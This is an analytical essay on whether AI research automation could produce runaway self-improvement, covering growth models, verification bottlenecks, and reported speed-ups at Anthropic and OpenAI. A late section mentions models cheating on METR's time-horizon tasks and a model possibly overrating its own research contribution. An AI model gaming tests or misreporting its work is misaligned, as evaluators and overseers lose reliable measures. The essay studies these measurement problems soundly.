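Economists have a standard model of the race between better researchers and harder problems, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure by a factor of about 700. The model gives the speed of improvement, A', as

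A' = δL^λ A^(1−d)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The constant *d* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

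A'/A = δL^λ A^(−d)

If *d* is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of A falls towards zero as A rises. A field with only human researchers can sustain steady growth by continually hiring more, and A then grows λ/d times as fast as the workforce.

Automated research changes this because A also determines how much AI labour is available. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed amount of computing power C, and AI doing all the research, L = CA. Substituting this into the model gives

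A' = δC^λ A^(1+λ−d)

and therefore

A'/A = δC^λ A^(λ−d)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than *d*, which is self-sustaining acceleration, and falls if λ is smaller. This test concerns percentage growth, so it is stricter than the threshold in the many-domain model, where gaining more points of accuracy in each round was enough.

The table shows how long each doubling of A takes for three values of *d*, with λ = 0.8. The first doubling takes 12 months in every case, and the values are invented for illustration.

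| Doubling of A | d = 0.5 (months) | d = 0.8 (months) | d = 1.1 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 78.0 |

At *d* = 0.5, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, so the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 64 months. At *d* = 1.1, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. Improvement never stops, but the tenth doubling takes six and a half years.

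A self-training loop that plateaus is like a jump down one of these columns. If it doubles A and then stalls, research continues as though it had skipped a row. The jump saves time, but it doesn't change λ or *d*, so it can't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

Ord notes that this model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, because A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model is optimistic in assuming that AI can do every part of the research and that a fixed supply of computers for experiments will not hold it back.

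### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists, two of them at METR, drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. Let *m* be the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

(λ/d) × m > 1

When AI does all the research, *m* is 1, and the condition reduces to λ > d.

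The economists estimate from history that λ/d is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate *m*, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Acceleration would require those 4.5 points to at least double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

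Recent gains appear to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which means that research effort doubled every 8 points, or rose by about 9% per point. The feedback is therefore a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration would require, even on a self-reported figure that the economists consider very likely too high. They conclude that no such acceleration is currently under way, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

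The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. With that figure and the others unchanged, λ/d is about 2.1, and research effort needs to double only every 9.4 points. The reported fourfold gain would then be just above the threshold. If the true gain were only twofold, it would be below the threshold on either estimate.

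The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year. If AI gave engineers little help at first and the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points, effort was doubling every 4.5 points by the end, which is the original threshold. Each new model could therefore be adding much more to research than one would estimate from the average. The economists ask AI companies to publish better data, such as how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

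These calculations hold computing power fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data. That spending could speed up progress even if the research feedback stayed below the threshold. This would not be runaway improvement as defined here, although someone looking only at benchmark scores could not tell the difference.

### Where limited verification enters

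AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. The economists expect the largest gains where checking takes little time and compute, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, which may require a large training run to test.

This unevenness can make an acceleration temporary. Suppose AI can optimise only the steps that use half of the computation for training a model. Even if it cut the computation for those steps to zero, the total would fall only by half, so overall efficiency would double and then stop rising. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

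Even with a reliable check, AI researchers can still run out of ideas. The economists cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve came from a single run, and the agents themselves did not improve during it. A more capable model might find ideas they missed, so the result is better evidence about a fixed model than about a sequence of improving ones.

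An acceleration could also be limited to tasks that are easy to verify. AI systems might get much better at finding efficient algorithms, and at mathematics and programming generally, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* forecasts this kind of split. In the economists' model, the feedback requires improvement only in the skills useful for AI research, so slow progress elsewhere would not necessarily stop it.

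The split might not last. An AI system that was good only at optimising algorithms could discover one that learns from very little data, or that continues to learn while in use. Such a discovery would help in the domains that had fallen behind. This is similar to one capability opening generation–verification gaps in others, but in research automation the transfer happens through a better learning algorithm rather than better judgement.

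Another possible obstacle is that some algorithms only help in large training runs. The economists illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more compute. A growth model that ignored this would badly overestimate what automated researchers could do with their existing compute.

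But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do.

The two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a METR note that they do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

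### Waiting for experiments

Even if AI could do all the thinking in a research project, the experiments would still take time to run. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, shows how much this limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and programming and 20 are unavoidable waiting. If AI does the thinking and programming 10 times as fast, the project takes 28 days and is 3.6 times as fast overall. If AI works 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days. It can't take less than 20 days, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

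In general, if a share *w* of the time is waiting and AI does everything else *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

and the limit is 1/w. A fivefold speed-up would still be dramatic, since it would fit five years of research into one. But as AI approached the limit, further gains in its capability would hardly speed up research at all, so the feedback would fade. For research to continue accelerating, the waiting would have to shrink as well.

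AI researchers might reduce the waiting by running smaller experiments, or by choosing them so well that they need fewer. Halving the waiting in this example from 20 days to 10 would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 10 times. Whether progress runs away therefore depends partly on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu, who are also among the nine economists, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input holds research back. Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.5.

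They derive a different condition for explosive growth in each case, assuming that AI labour grows while compute stays fixed. The table gives their conditions rewritten in terms of *d*, where γ is the weight of compute in research.

| How labour and compute combine | σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| They replace each other easily | Above 1 | λ > d |
| Intermediate case | 1 | (1 − γ)λ > d |
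| Research needs both | Below 1 | d < 0 |

In the earlier example with λ = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, growth accelerated. If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of one half, the left side of the condition falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and growth slows. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if *d* is negative, meaning each discovery makes further progress easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

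The estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ = 2.58 would allow runaway improvement.

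But research on larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. This reversed the result, with the estimate falling to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

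Neither number deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training. The second estimate depends heavily on this ratio, because it determines how many large experiments a company can run. A later estimate, which the nine economists cite, suggests that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

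The second version also offers a possible way around the shortage. If researchers can learn about a large model from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed, so it doesn't affect whether growth explodes. If AI researchers got steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, the same computers would support a growing number of useful experiments, much as they would support more checks if the verifier needed less compute as the generator improved.

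We would learn more from a direct experiment than from another regression. The nine economists suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### How short a cycle can become

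The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in cycles in which somebody proposes a change, tests it, and builds it into the next system. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. The generation time determines whether a model of AI progress can have a finite-time singularity, a date before which capability passes every finite level.

Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires the lengths of all future cycles to add up to a finite time and the improvements to add up to infinity. Cycle lengths must therefore shrink towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 12 can happen in a year, and capability is still finite at the end of the year because each cycle adds a finite amount. Cycles must also shrink fast enough, because cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink towards zero but still add up to an infinite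 time.

Slow checks can prevent a singularity, in which infinitely many cycles of improvement finish in a finite time. Suppose the thinking in the first cycle takes 12 months, and each new AI system thinks twice as fast as the last. Without any checking, the cycles take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 24 months. If every cycle also includes a one-month experiment, the cycles take 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months and so on, and only three are complete after 24 months. There is no singularity because every cycle takes more than a month, even though the experiment was a small part of the first one.

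But progress can still be fast. The cycles in this example shorten toward one month, so if each one doubles efficiency, efficiency eventually rises about 4,000-fold a year. If the check took six months, there would be at most two cycles a year, and efficiency would rise at most fourfold. Growth could still accelerate after the cycles stopped getting shorter, but only if each cycle multiplied capability by a larger factor than the one before.

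Ord considers it plausible that progress would begin at the exponential rate set by human researchers, then go through a period of self-sustaining acceleration as AI shortened the cycles. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, and it would finally level off as it neared some upper limit.

Cycle times differ between the loops. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of an AI system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He suggests that regulators might require leading companies to report how long their cycles take.

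Ord also warns against reading too much into measurements like the one the nine economists propose. Feedback above the threshold today is evidence for an explosion, but not proof, because the feedback may weaken as capability rises. Feedback that is now below the threshold may also strengthen. How far companies could shorten their cycles is separate evidence that the economists' threshold doesn't capture.

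A system could complete a singularity in efficiency without surpassing people in every field. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. Where no such scoring exists, performance may plateau even with unlimited computing power.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects many small losses to add up. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he agrees that AI systems are becoming central to building their successors and expects large, disruptive changes within a few years. But he thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, for three reasons.

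Lambert's first point concerns verification. An AI agent can work on lowering a model's error on a test set because it can measure its success with a single number. Lambert argues that the best researchers have a harder task, making many ideas work together and balancing many measures at once. A model with a lower test error is not always more useful. He recalls the hype about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, which never changed his job as a doctoral student.

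Lambert also expects little benefit from adding many more agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 tasks a day. Agents based on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. In the growth model, these diminishing returns correspond to a low λ. Lambert applies Amdahl's law, treating the judgement of the best few researchers and the time their experiments take as the part that does not speed up.

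Finally, computing power is expensive, and people will continue to decide who gets it. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but he doubts that any company would give billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems doing research entirely on their own.

The best reply is that most of these losses occur because AI systems are not yet good enough at research. One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction in the Amdahl's law analogy was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Another asked whether much of research might eventually become tasks that are easy to verify, on which large numbers of agents already work well. An AI system that matched the best human researchers could set tasks for the other agents, so human attention would no longer be the limit. Companies would also have a strong reason to give such systems more compute if the algorithms they found saved more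 compute than the systems used.

Research judgement may be easier to train than Lambert suggests. A developer could ask a model to predict which of two training methods will do better, run both on a small scale, and reward the correct prediction. The experiment's result would then provide external verification for a skill that resembles taste. But if judgement learned on small experiments didn't transfer to large ones, the model would learn to choose ideas that look good only at a small scale, and Lambert's objection would still hold.

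The reply is strong against the claim that human attention will always be the bottleneck, but weaker against the objection that experiments are costly. An AI system with excellent judgement still has to check its most important ideas in large training runs, unless it can predict the results of those runs almost perfectly. The reply also barely addresses whether ideas will get harder to find faster than AI improves.

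Lambert's forecast of linear progress is hard to test because the shape of a curve depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. A fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same history is linear in Elo but exponential in the odds of winning. The Epoch Capabilities Index raises the same problem, since the nine economists treat capability as the exponential of the index. A straight line on the index could fit both Lambert's forecast and a forecast of exponential growth.

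### The shape of progress on each view

If a model's own judgement sets the limit and compute is fixed, self-training should bring one burst of improvement and then a plateau. But because the relative gap that Song and colleagues measured in mathematics tends to rise with pre-training compute, each larger model could begin a new burst. Progress would then come in steps, and their timing would depend on how fast compute grew. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If growth slowed to twofold a year, a tenfold increase would take more than three years. Automating AI research could still bring improvement between the steps, since experiments can correct a model's mistaken judgement.

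If new capabilities open generation–verification gaps in other domains, self-training should start again without a larger model. Improvement would then last longer or, above the threshold in the many-domain model, accelerate. This would affect AI research as a whole only if the new capabilities included research skills such as choosing experiments. In that case, each additional point of general capability should raise research productivity by more than the last. Runaway improvement would still require these gains to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

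If external checks set the limit, progress should be uneven. Mathematics, programming and the parts of AI research with quick experiments would pull ahead, perhaps accelerating for a time. Fields where results take months or years would advance only as fast as those results arrived, with occasional jumps when somebody found a faster check. Forecasters could easily mistake this pattern for a general acceleration, because most benchmarks consist of tasks that are quick to mark. To tell the two apart, they would need to track outcomes that take longer to measure, such as whether customers keep buying a product or whether a treatment still helps patients after a year.

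## What measurements and forecasts of AI research automation show so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and these can be compared with the three views' predictions. Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. It is much less clear whether this acceleration will sustain itself. Outsiders also have few ways to check the figures.

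### The speed-up at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer was contributing about eight times as many lines as in earlier years, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited.

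Running time is among the easiest things in AI research to check, so the second result is what one would expect if external checks set the limit. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already optimised the code they use for real training runs, so the result doesn't mean that the company now trains models 52 times as fast.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027 if the trend continued. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure speed, because progress would not accelerate if Claude did a quarter of the research no faster than people would have.

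METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much AI development at Anthropic has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

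Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just under two times. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of speed attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

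These findings conflict less than they appear to, because progress could have doubled even though AI alone had not doubled it. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates.

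The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this level. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

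A twofold speed-up alone is not runaway improvement. METR compared the average pace in two periods, which can't show whether the pace is still rising. A pace that jumped to 1.9 times its old level and stayed there would produce the same average as one that climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times over the year. Anthropic's training compute was also growing, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it occurs with compute held fixed.

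### A steadier trend elsewhere

The public record shows less acceleration. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, so their difference is weak evidence of acceleration at OpenAI.

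One reason for the contrast is that companies use their best models internally before releasing them. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes these unreleased models, while Epoch's index relies on public ones. METR's estimate also depends on choices about the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices.

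METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so part of the apparent acceleration would come from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests the opposite, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so score higher on them than it would in Epoch's independent tests. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the scores of the unreleased models.

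The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be several times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he added that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of researchers' messier work. He compared forecasts with OpenAI's record of real tasks and found that the length of task its agents could complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

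### What OpenAI's agents can do

Those records come from OpenAI's two reports on research acceleration. In September, the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November found that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

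A rough calculation from these figures can show rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, then the task length that agents complete half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length they complete 80% of the time rises only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate would take more than a year and a half to double.

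The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, so they are less certain. But they agree with Naam's finding, and the difference matters for automation. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if somebody can quickly tell its successes from its failures. Otherwise a researcher has to check everything, which may take more time than the agent saves. OpenAI's researchers already face this problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

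OpenAI warns that the rise in success may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers give to agents. The results also vary widely between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Success without human help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25 |

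The pattern in the table doesn't fit the external-checks view well, even though that view predicts uneven progress. Agents do worst at writing serving code, whose speed is easy to measure, and much better at answering technical questions, which often have no automatic check. The tasks also differ in length and difficulty, so the table can't isolate the effect of verification.

The LessWrong proponent of the view that new capabilities open new gaps expected AI to teach itself missing skills by building its own training environments. OpenAI's agents can sometimes build such environments, but they succeed only 29% of the time.

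People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

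*RSI Bench*, a December test from the data company Scale AI, measures research ability with outside scoring. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. Each task gives an agent a working baseline and up to 12 hours on a high-end chip, or the equivalent on several, to improve it. The agent can run a validation script as often as it likes to check its progress, but a hidden test determines its score. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 100 is the theoretical best. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points and scores 71.

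GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7, compared with 24.9 for GPT-6 Astra. No model averaged more than 6.2 on pre-training tasks. The scores can't establish Yi and Gosai's conclusion that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The theoretical best is often unattainable, so a score of 30 could be poor or excellent, and the published results include no human researchers for comparison. AI could also speed up research considerably by helping people, which is how Anthropic's staff say it mainly helps them. The weak pre-training results are more informative because they suggest that agents struggle most where testing an idea means training a model, although the small computing budget may have made those tasks unusually hard.

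### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made researchers there more than twice as productive.

The first step separates algorithms from compute. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each contributes half of the growth and compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 units, to double the total. If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast. To allow for AI's uncertain share of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

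The second step accounts for researchers needing experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays the same, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required increase in labour keeps growing. Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, while stressing that the true figure could be much higher or lower. This is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

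The agreement gives some support to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if the claim meant that AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything.

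OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents, a question that leaves less room for exaggeration than asking for a speedup multiple. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Under Cotra's assumption about experiments, the compute answer implies a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

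Both figures are far below ten. OpenAI's staff may have been reluctant to give up colleagues, and if they assumed they would keep older agents, the figures reflect only the advantage of the newest ones. The two companies may also differ. But these factors seem very unlikely to explain a sixfold difference, so at least one of the surveys probably measures productivity poorly.

This uncertainty matters for forecasts of runaway improvement. A tenfold gain in labour that keeps rising would be a strong sign of compounding, but a 1.7-fold gain could easily be too small to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

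### Measurements that are hard to verify

A closed loop fails when a model's judgement no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Researchers who measure AI progress face a similar problem, because they increasingly rely on AI to judge work that takes people a lot of effort to check. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index based on those ratings will be too high. If newer versions overrate it more, the index will rise faster than Claude's real contribution. Having people outside Anthropic rate a fixed sample of the work could reveal either error.

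METR's estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11 hours if attempts that cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The two estimates differ by more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure seems better for measuring research ability, but it only works if evaluators detect the cheating.

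Hidden tests are one defence. RSI Bench's developers also have agents try to break each grader before they accept a task. These checks only help when the research result is a number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers written for a machine learning conference. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, both projects would have passed an automatic measure of completed engineering.

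The most informative measurements can be the hardest for the public to check. Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

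Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the report because METR has close ties to the industry and published two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. METR took no payment for the work and was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so there is little reason to suspect it wrote what Anthropic wanted. But METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed about it.

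METR also acknowledges that AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to verify. Progress on these tasks could double while progress on vaguer work rose much less. One would expect this pattern if external checks limit improvement, but AECI couldn't detect it.

Public data from other companies is patchy too. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of their improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last would be especially useful for distinguishing AI that speeds up people's research from AI that can do its own.

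### The spread of forecasts

METR's report moved some forecasts sharply. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to 75%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, still gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which the group defines as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. By November, every forecaster in the group considered 2027 likely, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

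The group's model mainly extrapolated METR's time horizons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of that method "huge", because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They add company revenue and their preferred measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate this speed-up by repeatedly doubling the amount above 1, so a speed-up of 2 times becomes 3, then 5, then 9. None of these measures separates work that is easy to check from work that isn't, so extrapolating them assumes that verification will not become a much greater obstacle than it has been.

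In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. The comparison with mathematics assumes that AI research can be checked well enough for the same methods to work. This is more plausible for optimising code, where a computer can time the result, than for choosing a research direction.

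OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a probability estimate, and OpenAI states no assumption about verification alongside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that people at OpenAI still set priorities and assess results. OpenAI also expects that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

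The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later, with a median date of 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May, before METR's report, and has since said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. The median date doesn't depend on any shared assumption about verification.

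The last column of the table considers what should happen to each forecast if researchers proved that closed self-training loops always plateau.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Treatment of verification | Effect of a proven plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Assumes no much greater obstacle | Barely moves |
| Christiano | Much faster progress within a year or two | Compares research with mathematics | Barely moves |
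| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not addressed, though people assess results | Barely moves |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | Not addressed | Slightly later |

Most of these forecasts would barely change because they concern AI research, where experiments and people check the results, rather than closed loops. The trend-based forecasts also already include any contribution from closed loops. Song and colleagues found in 2024 that such loops levelled off within two or three rounds, and the models on Epoch's index have kept improving since.

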